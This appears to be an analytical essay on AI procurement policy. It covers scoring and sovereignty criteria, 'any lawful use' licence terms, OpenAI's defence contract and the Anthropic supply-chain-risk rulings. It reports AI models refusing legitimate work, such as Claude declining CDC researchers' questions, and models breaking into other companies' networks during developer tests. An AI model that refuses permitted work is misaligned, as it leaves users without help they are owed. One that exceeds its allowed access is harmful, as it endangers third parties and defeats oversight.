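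The three surviving teams are to get about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips each. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *독파모, LG·SK·업스테이지 ‘3파전’* puts the total support at 120 billion won, or roughly $90 million. The ministry expects to choose two finalists in February 2027, but it is still discussing the scoring criteria with the teams and wants a "moving target" that follows changes in the technology. Changing the criteria makes sense for capability, where last year's test may be too easy, but it is a poor way to encourage safety work that takes a year. Because the teams are consulted, one could also lobby against any test on which it expects to do badly.

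The South Korean government also plans to put 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) into a separate programme for frontier models from March 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026). It is considering giving the finalists an advantage there but has not decided on one. Teams are therefore deciding how much to spend on safety before the rules exist for the programme that offers most of the possible reward.

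### Leaving ordinary competition

A government can also invoke national security to exempt a purchase from the normal rules. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement opens many public purchases to suppliers from member countries, but Article III lets a government take any action, or withhold any information, that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests when buying arms or making purchases indispensable for national security or defence. The phrase "it considers necessary" leaves much of the judgment to the government.

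EU law is stricter. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets member states protect essential security interests connected with arms, but not in ways that harm competition in products without a specifically military purpose, so it doesn't easily cover a model that its developer also sells to banks and schools. The main directive on public purchasing, from 2014, has a wider exemption for sensitive contracts, but it applies only if less intrusive measures can't protect the country's security. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice applied similar limits when it ruled against Austria for giving the printing of passports and other official documents directly to one company. Austria had not shown that a competition with confidentiality requirements would have failed to protect its security.

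The UK's Procurement Act 2023 requires less of the buyer. A public body can exempt a contract by determining that this is necessary for national security, and it then has no duty under the Act to publish notices or choose the most advantageous tender. It can still hold a competition. The Act also lets a body withhold sensitive details from public notices while following the ordinary process, so a need for secrecy isn't always a reason to use the exemption.

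Secrecy is the buyer's best argument for abandoning open competition, because a published list of the attacks that a defence ministry most wants its model to resist could help an enemy. But the ministry could hold a confidential competition instead. It could invite three developers with security clearance, give them the criteria and weights in confidence, and rank them on classified tests. Each developer would have the same direct reason to invest in safety as in a public ranking, because it would still know how it would be scored. The developers would lose some of the indirect reward from other customers, and outsiders couldn't check for favouritism, though an independent official with clearance could do some of that.

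If the ministry instead negotiates with one developer, safety depends on how credibly the ministry can threaten to walk away.

### The effect on safety

In the cyber-defence purchase, adding a weight for independence can change the winner. Suppose the ministry starts with the weights of 45% for capability, 30% for safety and 25% for price. It then gives independence 20% of the total and reduces the other weights in proportion, so safety falls from 30% to 24%. A is a domestic company and scores 90 for independence, while B and C are foreign and score 60 each.

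| | Total without independence | 20% for independence, taken from every criterion | 20% for independence, taken from price alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 77.9 | **80.3** | **79.9** |
| B | **82.05** | 77.6 | 79.05 |
| C | 80.2 | 76.2 | 78.2 |

A wins even though its safety mark is 30 points below B's. If the weight for independence is taken from every criterion, A overtakes B once independence reaches about 12% of the total. At 20%, B would need 11 more safety points to win, and C would need 17, which would put its safety mark above 100. If the ministry takes the full 20% from price instead, safety keeps its 30% weight and B needs only three more safety points.

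Scoring independence weakens the incentive to improve safety because it gives one developer a lead, not because it reduces safety's share of the score. In the earlier model of two equal developers competing for $200 million, with safety at 30% of the score, one more safety point was worth $2.22 million. Shrinking every weight by a fifth to make room for independence leaves that figure unchanged, because the random part of the total also shrinks by a fifth. But a 30-mark lead on independence, worth six points of the total, cuts the value of a safety point to $1.74 million, and a 60-mark lead cuts it to $840,000.

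An eligibility rule can therefore do less harm than a heavy weight. If the rule leaves two or three equal developers in the contest, a safety point is still worth $2.22 million to each of them, but it is worth nothing if only one remains. South Korea still has three teams, but most countries have few developers that could make a serious offer, and many have none. Excluded developers also have no reason to improve safety for this customer, and one of them may have had the safest model.

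| | What outsiders can see | Room for protectionism | What safety can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | The criteria and weights, and sometimes the scores | Limited by the size of the weight | Win the contract, if the lead on independence isn't too large |
| Eligibility rule | The rule, and perhaps who failed it | Large, because no score can rescue an excluded developer | Decide among the developers that remain |
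| Exemption from competition | Often very little | Largest, because there may be no other offer to compare | Whatever the buyer writes into the criteria or negotiates |

### What independence is worth

A government that relies on a foreign developer risks losing its support. The Commission's guidance describes a level-2 service as one that would keep running if the provider lost access to the underlying technology, but would no longer get updates or security patches. Without them, an AI system would become less safe over time.

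Independence can also help with safety more directly. Lee Seung-hyun, vice president of the Korean AI company 42Maru, told Weekly Kyunghyang that a developer that borrows trained weights can't easily trace or correct the errors in them. That is a good reason to examine borrowed parts closely, but it doesn't show that a home-made part is safer, particularly if other users have tested the borrowed one for years.

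Critics suspect that governments use security to justify buying from domestic companies. In Fermigier's *Comparing the European Commission's Cloud Sovereignty Framework with the EuroStack Proposal* (2025), an industry initiative welcomed the Commission's criteria as strikingly close to its own plan for a "Buy European" law. The criteria award marks for investment and jobs in the EU, which supports the critics' suspicion because a provider can employ thousands of Europeans and still depend on foreign software. These marks may also cause legal trouble, because the WTO's procurement agreement forbids buyers to consider "offsets" in the purchases it covers. Offsets are conditions that encourage local development, such as requirements for domestic content or investment.

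The award itself looks less protectionist. The Next Web's *EU awards its €180 million sovereign cloud contract to four European providers* (2026) took the Proximus group's success as a sign that foreign technology can qualify if European control over it is strict enough. heise online's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* raised the opposite concern, that large American providers might meet the criteria more easily than small European ones. The minimum level seems mostly to address the risk of losing a service, while parts of the score look more like industrial policy.

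A price adjustment would help separate the two, because the ministry would have to say what it fears and how much that would cost. In the earlier price-adjusted version of the cyber-defence purchase, B's adjusted price was $1.2 million lower than A's. Suppose B is foreign and replacing it in a hurry after a cut-off would cost the ministry $50 million. A's independence is then worth more than $1.2 million only if the chance of a cut-off during the contract is above 2.4%. Officials can argue about that percentage, and auditors can ask how they reached it. The calculation leaves out jobs at A's headquarters and doesn't change the reward for each extra point of safety.

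The ministry can also reduce its dependence by keeping a second supplier ready, which was one of the Commission's reasons for awarding four contracts. If a tested backup reduced the cost of replacing B to $5 million, the chance of a cut-off would have to exceed 24% to justify choosing A. The backup also costs money, but the ministry can choose both suppliers partly on safety.

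## Making unrestricted use a condition of award

A ministry can exclude developers because of the terms they offer as well as where they come from. If it will sign only with developers that allow every lawful use of a model, a developer that forbids some lawful uses can't win, even though those restrictions might have earned it marks under a safety criterion.

Making unrestricted use a condition of award is much harsher than deducting marks for a developer's restrictions. In the cyber-defence purchase with weights of 45/30/25, B led with 82.05 points, ahead of C with 80.2 and A with 77.9. Suppose B bans customers from using its model to monitor their own citizens, and evaluators take five marks off its capability because of the ban. B's total falls to 79.8, just behind C, but B could keep the ban and still win with two more marks on safety. If the ministry instead requires developers to allow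 any lawful use, no improvement in its marks can win B the contract while it keeps the ban. The contract goes to C if C accepts the term, or to A, which has a safety mark of 55, if C has a similar ban.

Refusing the term also costs a developer the same amount whether it bans one narrow use or 20 broad ones. If two equal developers compete for a $200 million contract at a 20% margin, each has an even chance of earning $40 million, so one that refuses the term gives up $20 million in expected profit. If a whole department adopts the term, a developer that refuses it loses all of that department's business.

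### From defence contracts to civilian ones

Hegseth invoked President Trump's policy of American AI "dominance" in a memo of 9 January 2026, issued by the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. In a passage quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, he gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to add the "any lawful use" wording to AI contracts. He also wanted benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days, to serve as a primary criterion for buying. Defense One (2026) explained that under the new wording, AI would have to meet only the legal standard that the department applies to force in general.

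In March GSA proposed similar terms for civilian agencies. Its *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would require a developer to grant an irrevocable licence "for any lawful Government purpose". The developer's system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the company's discretionary policies. The clause would override conflicting commercial terms, so a developer couldn't restore its limits through its usage policy. However, an agency and a contractor could agree to change the licence terms for a particular order, so an agency could have let Cedar keep a restriction.

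The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that filed comments with three other organisations, objected that companies would have to disable any guardrail that might block a government request. Contractors also objected that the licence was too broad.

On 17 June GSA dropped both provisions. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) explain in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that the new licence covered only the purposes and scope of work in each contract, and only features that the developer sold commercially. The Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, welcomed the narrower licence in its *PSC Statement on GSA AI Clause Comments* (2026).

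The final clause took effect on 19 October, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. GSA issued it as a deviation from its regulations, which serves as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. None of the reported changes since June restores the any-lawful-purpose licence or the ban on refusals. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, reports that Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, which had joined EFF's comments, called the final terms "a significant improvement". He would be unlikely to say that if either provision had returned.

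Civilian agencies can still put pressure on a developer whose model refuses too often. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), the final clause still overrides developers' commercial terms, so an agency might write a contested use into the scope of work and argue that it prevails over the developer's policy. Agencies may also test a model for safety, bias and "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, has said she didn't know exactly what ideological content meant. An official might apply the phrase to a refusal that includes a moral explanation.

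The civilian rules no longer require unrestricted use, but Hegseth's order for defence contracts does. In June the president made it riskier for companies to defy such policies. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* explains that he told national security agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly violate the policies in his memorandum.

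### Which safeguards the term reaches

A usage limit is a rule about what customers may do with a model, such as a ban on tracking protesters. Technical safety is about how the model behaves, for example whether it resists manipulation, invents facts or attacks systems outside its task. A developer could give up usage limits and keep its technical safety work, but the two overlap because developers use filters and trained refusals both to enforce their rules and to prevent accidents.

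| Safeguard | Does an "any lawful use" licence reach it? | Would GSA's March ban on refusals have reached it? |
|---|---|---|
| Contractual ban on a lawful use | Yes | Yes |
| Filter that blocks a lawful request | Unclear | Yes, if it enforces a discretionary policy |
| Refusal trained into the model | Unclear | Perhaps, but with no duty to retrain |
| Monitoring that records use without blocking it | Probably not | No, though other parts of the draft restricted staff from reading government data |
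| Testing before release, and protection against theft | No | No |

The second row could cover many safeguards. If no law requires Cedar to block jailbreaks, an official could call its jailbreak filter a discretionary policy, even though the filter also protects the ministry. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) interprets the March wording as affecting filters and other runtime guardrails where they go beyond what the law requires.

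The exemption for retraining might have let developers keep a refusal trained into the model's weights, while they had to remove a separate filter that did the same job. This would have given them a reason to train restrictions into the weights, even though a separate filter is much easier to loosen for verified staff.

If the unrestricted-use term covers only usage limits, testing and theft protection still count for as much as the scoring rule allows. If it also covers filters, as Tillipman's reading of the January memo implies, a developer gets no return from this customer on the money it spent building those filters.

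### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI published extracts from its classified-network agreement the day after signing it. The agreement lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes", which is in substance what Hegseth wanted. OpenAI also announced three "red lines", but the corresponding contract wording is narrower.

| OpenAI's red line | Published contract wording, in substance | What the wording adds to existing rules |
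|---|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, including through personal data bought commercially | Possibly a real limit, if agencies could otherwise buy and use such data lawfully |
| No directing of autonomous weapons | No independent direction of these weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | Little on its own |
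| No high-stakes automated decisions | No decisions for which the same authorities require human approval | Little on its own |

The surveillance wording in the table dates from 2 March and followed public criticism. The earlier text barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of private information. The newer version is better because it names a practice that might otherwise be lawful, but the word "intentionally" leaves room for surveillance that officials describe as incidental. According to OpenAI, the department also confirmed that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement.

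OpenAI argues that the contract preserves today's standards even if the government later changes its laws or policies. The extracts cite the 2023 version of the department's directive on autonomous weapons, but only in a sentence about testing. The limit on autonomous weapons refers to "Department policy" without a date. This difference could matter soon, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year. If an update relaxed a requirement for human control, OpenAI could cite the reference to the 2023 version, while the department could cite the undated wording.

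OpenAI's better protections are technical. It runs the model in the cloud, keeps "full discretion" over its safety systems, and involves staff with security clearances. If this arrangement works as described, a developer can accept a broad usage term without giving up technical safety. But it is unclear from the extracts what happens when a filter blocks a lawful request. Contrary to OpenAI's suggestion, cloud-only deployment is also not a complete barrier to autonomous weapons, because a drone with a data link could take instructions from a remote model. The Intercept (2026) pointed out in March that OpenAI had released only snippets of the deal, so outsiders can't check the rest.

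Far less is public about Google's and xAI's terms. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* describes plans to put xAI's Grok on classified and unclassified networks but gives no contract terms. Both companies agreed to classified work after Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include the any-lawful-use term, so they probably accepted it. OpenAI claims that other developers, which it competes with and doesn't name, have reduced or removed guardrails in national security work and relied mainly on usage policies.

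### The "minimal refusal rates" paper

The Intercept obtained a version of the OpenAI agreement, numbered P00003, through a freedom-of-information request. Under this version, OpenAI's work included testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". The Intercept had asked the department for signed contracts only and told it to leave out drafts, and nothing marks the document as a draft. A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version P00003.

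OpenAI says it never agreed to the phrase and that it came from a draft. The Justice Department lawyer had confirmed that the document was the signed contract, but withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Days later, the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and promised the correct one, but gave no date. Jacob Bliss, a department spokesperson, said the phrase does not appear in "any active" contract with OpenAI.

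If the phrase is in no active contract but was in one that a later version replaced, Bliss's denial is true and OpenAI's is false. The document signed on 6 February is the best evidence against OpenAI's account, though it could be a draft with the same number as the final text. The department could settle the question by releasing the correct P00003. The classified agreement of 27 February has the same heading about mission models, but officials redacted everything under it.

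Khlaaf told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably means little or no safeguards. It could also mean fewer mistaken refusals. Suppose the ordinary model refuses 200 of 1,000 lawful requests from military analysts, 180 because it mistakes routine work for misuse and 20 because it rightly declines tasks it does badly. Removing the 180 mistaken refusals would not reduce safety, but removing all 200 would give analysts 20 answers they shouldn't trust. A target for the refusal rate doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of refusal, so the department would do better to measure mistaken refusals and unreliable answers separately and set a limit for each.

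### The buyer's case

Voters choose the government that commands the armed forces, and legislatures and courts decide what those forces may do. OpenAI and Anthropic are unelected and can rewrite their usage policies without a vote or a public hearing. Under the White House memorandum, commanders and agency heads remain accountable for how they use AI, but it is hard to hold a commander responsible for a decision that a supplier's policy prevented. Even Khlaaf, who criticises the department's approach to safety, told The Intercept it was worrying that private corporations could make decisions in warfare that are "ultimately state obligations".

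A refusal can also lead to deaths. A ship's crew might have 90 seconds to work out which of several approaching objects are missiles. If the model refuses to rank them because the request looks like targeting, the crew loses help it was counting on. The consumer version of ChatGPT does refuse to prioritise targets for drone strikes, according to The Intercept. The department also worries about rivals. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* describes the January memo as partly a response to adversaries that don't operate under the same constraints.

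The argument about lives is strongest against refusals that nobody expects. If a navy knows before it signs that a model won't help with targeting, it can train its crews with another system. It may still want the better model, but officials can weigh the capability lost to the restriction in advance.

### The developers' and civil-society case

The main objection to relying on the law is that most of it was written before anyone could do these things cheaply. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026) describes a hypothetical agency that analyses the language of people who apply for disability benefits, then targets those most likely to abandon an appeal. The group argues that no current law prohibits such profiling, but that most AI companies' terms do. This may overstate the gap in the law, since officials must still apply the legal tests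 for benefits, but an applicant would find it hard to discover the profiling and challenge it.

The government also makes the first judgment about what is lawful. Americans for Responsible Innovation points to surveillance and drone programmes under President Obama that ran for years before courts meaningfully reviewed them. AI would make such delays more harmful. Suppose a labour ministry adopts an unlawful rule for cutting off benefits, and a court takes 30 days to stop it. In that time, caseworkers processing 2,000 claims a day would apply the rule to 60,000, while a model processing 100,000 a day would apply it to three million.

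Developers may also know where their models fail. The department accepted this in its 2025 contracts, writing that leading developers "have advanced risk forecasting tradecraft", as quoted by AI Now Institute. Khlaaf doubts it, citing OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures that their models had broken into other companies' networks during tests. Her objection to companies assessing their own risks is a good reason to distrust a developer that calls its model safe. It is a weaker reason to distrust one that calls its model unfit for a task, because that developer is turning down revenue.

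This argument supports limits on tasks that a model does badly, and the developer could lift those limits once the model improves. It doesn't support a ban on tasks that the model does well but the developer considers wrong. A company can refuse to sell its model for those uses, but its technical knowledge gives it no special authority over what the government may do.

### Middle courses

An agency could allow any lawful use except a short list of named exclusions. The list should describe activities, not just repeat that they must be legal. According to the Arms Control Association, in June the president banned the use of advanced AI for "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance of US citizens. That ban adds little to a contract that already permits only lawful use. A ban on tracking Americans with purchased location data would be much clearer.

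The agency should put the same list in its call for offers, so that every developer competes on the same terms. If each developer negotiates its own limits, one that insists on a ban may lose its chance at $20 million to a rival that drops it. If the exclusion applies to everyone, neither can gain by dropping the ban. OpenAI says it asked the department to offer OpenAI's terms to all AI companies, which would have helped prevent this kind of undercutting if the limits were firm.

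For uses that are objectionable only because the model is unreliable, the agency could make permission depend on testing. OpenAI's contract already cites the directive's requirement that autonomous systems be rigorously tested in realistic conditions before deployment. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than 1% of the time, testers need about 300 independent trials without a failure. For a limit of 0.1%, they need about 3,000. GovCIO Media reports that the department aims to deploy new frontier models within 30 days of their public release, so testers would have to run 100 trials a day to finish 3,000 in time. The department may have to accept a longer wait for the most sensitive uses.

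Such tests would also reward technical safety. A developer whose model passed could receive orders for the newly permitted work, while one whose model failed would have a reason to improve it. The government would decide which uses to permit, and independent testers could check a developer's claim that its model is or isn't safe enough for a particular use.

Congress could also prohibit particular uses by statute. The "any lawful use" term would then exclude those uses, and no developer would have to risk an award by insisting on the limit. But courts and legislators can't easily enforce a statute against classified uses they don't know about, so an agency may still need named exclusions and inspectors with clearance to check that officials respect them.

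## Excluding a developer on security grounds

A developer that refuses an "any lawful use" term can expect to lose the contract. When Anthropic refused one in February 2026, the US government went further. Besides declining to buy Anthropic's models on Anthropic's terms, it excluded them from the Defense Department's supply chain, so that contractors couldn't use them in their work for the department. It also tried to penalise unrelated business, such as a civilian agency's use of Claude or a defence contractor's use of it for payroll. The courts have treated these three responses differently, and a developer deciding whether to keep a safeguard would want to know which of them it risks.

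### From two contract limits to a ban

Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms for defence use had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With those bans in place, the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

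In autumn 2025, while discussing a wider deployment of Claude, the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. It still allowed a lot of military work, including weapons development, foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026).

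Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued the point by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei wrote that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law didn't anticipate. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred one.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other vendors, none of which had ever raised such concerns. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

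A little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments that relied on it. Hegseth then announced that he was directing his department to designate the company, and that no firm doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Within days, GSA suspended access to Claude and the Treasury removed it. OpenAI signed its classified-network agreement on the day of the deadline, and by May Hegseth's department had agreements with seven firms.

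The formal justification came after the announcements. Michael wrote a four-page memo on 2 March, Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March, and notices under two laws reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." The department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Lin dates that order to 5 March, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), drawing on the appeals court's opinion, gives 6 March.

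Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, one for each law. On 26 March, Lin temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and one of the designations. On 8 April, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation, the only one to stay in force through the summer. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having courts manage how the department obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

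### Two laws with different wording

Both laws let officials shut a supplier out of sensitive purchases without the usual process for barring a contractor. They define the risk differently.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The 2011 defence authorisation act | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
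| What they might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What officials must find | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Main procedural check | A written explanation to committees of Congress | Advance notice to the supplier and a chance to respond |
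| Outcome for Anthropic | Designation overturned on 27 August | Designation upheld on 25 September |

Under either law, an official could easily exclude a company that hid malicious code in its software on behalf of a foreign government. Anthropic had instead told the department openly what it would not allow, so both cases depended on whether an open restriction could count as a supply-chain risk.

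### Judge Lin's ruling

Judge Lin held that a supplier's probing questions and stubborn insistence on contract terms could not justify excluding it under section 3252. She read the law as aimed at covert acts and hacks, and wrote that such behavior doesn't make a supplier a potential adversary.

She also found that the stated risk didn't match the technology. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. But undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the department's systems. It can only offer a replacement, which the department tests before approving. Michael told the court on 17 March that interference during an operation was reasonably likely. A week later he discussed only the risk from updates. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier in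 itself than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

The department had also skipped steps. Hegseth had certified that no less intrusive measure was available, but nothing the department gave the court discussed one. The department's own regulations called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

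Lin then turned to the First Amendment, which bars the government from punishing people for protected speech. Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's actions, but the government could still win by proving that it would have taken them anyway. Much of Lin's evidence came from officials' statements. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic engaged "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" in his announcement.

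The government replied that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused the term without speaking out. Lin rejected this for two reasons. The department had accepted the restrictions for two years without calling them a security risk. It had also told the court that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract allowed, which implies that accepting the term would not have removed the risk. She concluded that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it due process by giving it no notice or chance to respond beforehand.

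Anthropic did not win on every claim. Lin rejected its argument that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and found that several agencies had made no final decision for her to overturn. She also stressed that the department is free to choose its AI supplier and may lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Four weeks later a panel of the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under section 4713 by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

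The majority first chose a lenient standard. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the judges asked only whether Hegseth's determination was reasonable and resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

They then read "manipulate" in a neutral sense, to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On this reading, a developer that trains a model to refuse certain tasks manipulates it, because the developer is controlling how the model works. *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reported that Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition depends "on what Anthropic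 does, not why Anthropic does it".

Two incidents persuaded the majority that the department's fear was reasonable. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had reportedly objected to a military operation. Both look like weaker evidence in Lin's account. The agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. The objection was a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor. Media reports that Anthropic filed in court identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Before the designation, Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

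The majority also excused the department's failure to give advance notice, reasoning that a response from Anthropic would not have changed Hegseth's decision. Lin had refused to assume the same about the steps the department skipped under the older law. She thought Hegseth might have decided differently with fuller information, particularly about how little access Anthropic has to a model in use.

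Finally, the majority found no link between the exclusion and Anthropic's advocacy. In its view, the department excluded the company for refusing a contract term that officials considered essential.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Steptoe, she read section 4713 as requiring the same malicious intent as section 3252, so she would have held the exclusion unlawful. The words before "otherwise manipulate" support her, since sabotage and malicious functions both involve bad intent. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority answered that the law uses "manipulate" in two places and that the word doesn't always imply a bad motive. Congress's change from "adversary" in the older law to "any person" in the newer one doesn't settle whether malice is required, because a person can act maliciously without being an adversary of the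 United States. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Lawfare, 2026), Frazier criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, and the rulings are compatible on the two definitions. Their findings on motive are harder to reconcile. Lin found that Anthropic's speech was a substantial reason for the government's conduct, while the majority found no connection on much the same facts. They differ partly because Lin judged the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation together, and the first two contain most of the insults, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower exclusion.

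### What each court allowed

| Act | What the government did | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining to buy | Refused a contract that kept the two bans | Allowed, unless the reason is to punish speech | Allowed |
| Excluding Anthropic from the department's supply chain | Barred its products from the department's systems and from contractors' work for it | Unlawful under section 3252 | Lawful under section 4713 |
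| Penalising unrelated business | Told civilian agencies to drop Claude and contractors to end all dealings with Anthropic | Unlawful | Not covered by the ruling |

Anthropic's own lawyer argued in May that the government can choose not to buy a model that doesn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

The government's lawyers conceded that no law authorised Hegseth to ban contractors from all commercial activity with Anthropic. They asked Lin to assume he hadn't meant his announcement of the ban literally. She replied that the announcement was unqualified and took effect at once, and that the department could enforce it by quietly declining to hire companies that ignored it.

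The remaining exclusion covers work done for the department. According to a contractors' guide on Mondaq, a contractor may not use Claude to perform a contract to which officials have applied the exclusion, but using it elsewhere in the business is not necessarily prohibited. So a firm building a radar might have to stop using Claude to write the radar's software, but could keep using it to answer customers' emails. Its staff would have to be able to show that they kept the two uses separate.

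Steptoe noted on 19 October that the department still had not posted the formal exclusion order needed to apply the ban broadly. Yet the department had suggested that certain systems must be free of Anthropic's products even when nobody uses those products to perform a contract, which may go beyond the law.

The outcome of both cases could still change. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the panel had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could be used against every government contractor. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted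 that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by then, and the two sides had evidently not settled, since they were still filing against each other. Lin's permanent injunction remains in place, according to National Law Review.

### What the dispute cost Anthropic

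Anthropic told Lin that if all the government's measures took full effect, it would lose 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other defence-related customers, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its 2026 revenue. More than 100 business customers had contacted the company with doubts about working with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract had switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

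The switch had already happened, but the billions were Anthropic's own forecast, made while it was asking a court for help. That forecast covered measures that Lin blocked after 27 days. Nobody has published an estimate of what the exclusion still in force has cost on its own.

The government argued that Anthropic had suffered little harm, citing sources from April and June that reported growing revenue. Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after she had blocked the measures. Revenue growth also doesn't rule out harm, because a company can double its revenue and still earn less than it would have without a government ban. For the same reason, the growth doesn't show that customers rewarded Anthropic for keeping its limits. They may have cared more about Mythos, a powerful new model that Anthropic announced in April.

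Some parts of the government remained customers or wanted to be. According to news reports in the court record, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, began deploying Mythos that spring. Amodei met senior White House officials on 17 April to discuss working together on the model. A developer with a capable enough model can apparently keep some government business through a dispute like this, but one with a weaker model might not.

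### Did other developers change course?

Trade associations representing government contractors told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without prior findings or process. A group of 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the risks of AI. These are credible statements of fear, but they came from supporters of Anthropic's case and don't show that any company weakened a safeguard.

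Rivals' contract terms don't show that the threat to designate Anthropic influenced other developers. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" on the day of the deadline, but Hegseth had demanded that wording from every supplier in January, before he threatened Anthropic, so OpenAI might have accepted it anyway. Three days later, after public criticism, OpenAI tightened its surveillance clause, moving away from what Hegseth had demanded. In June, GSA dropped its proposed ban on refusals after contractors and civil-liberties groups objected, so that decision isn't clear evidence that the dispute influenced civilian buyers.

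Better evidence would come from comparing how the government versions of several models responded to the same requests before and after February. The comparison would also need to separate developers that sell to the military from those that don't, because models change every few months for many other reasons. The department could run this comparison on its own systems, though it has little reason to publish the results.

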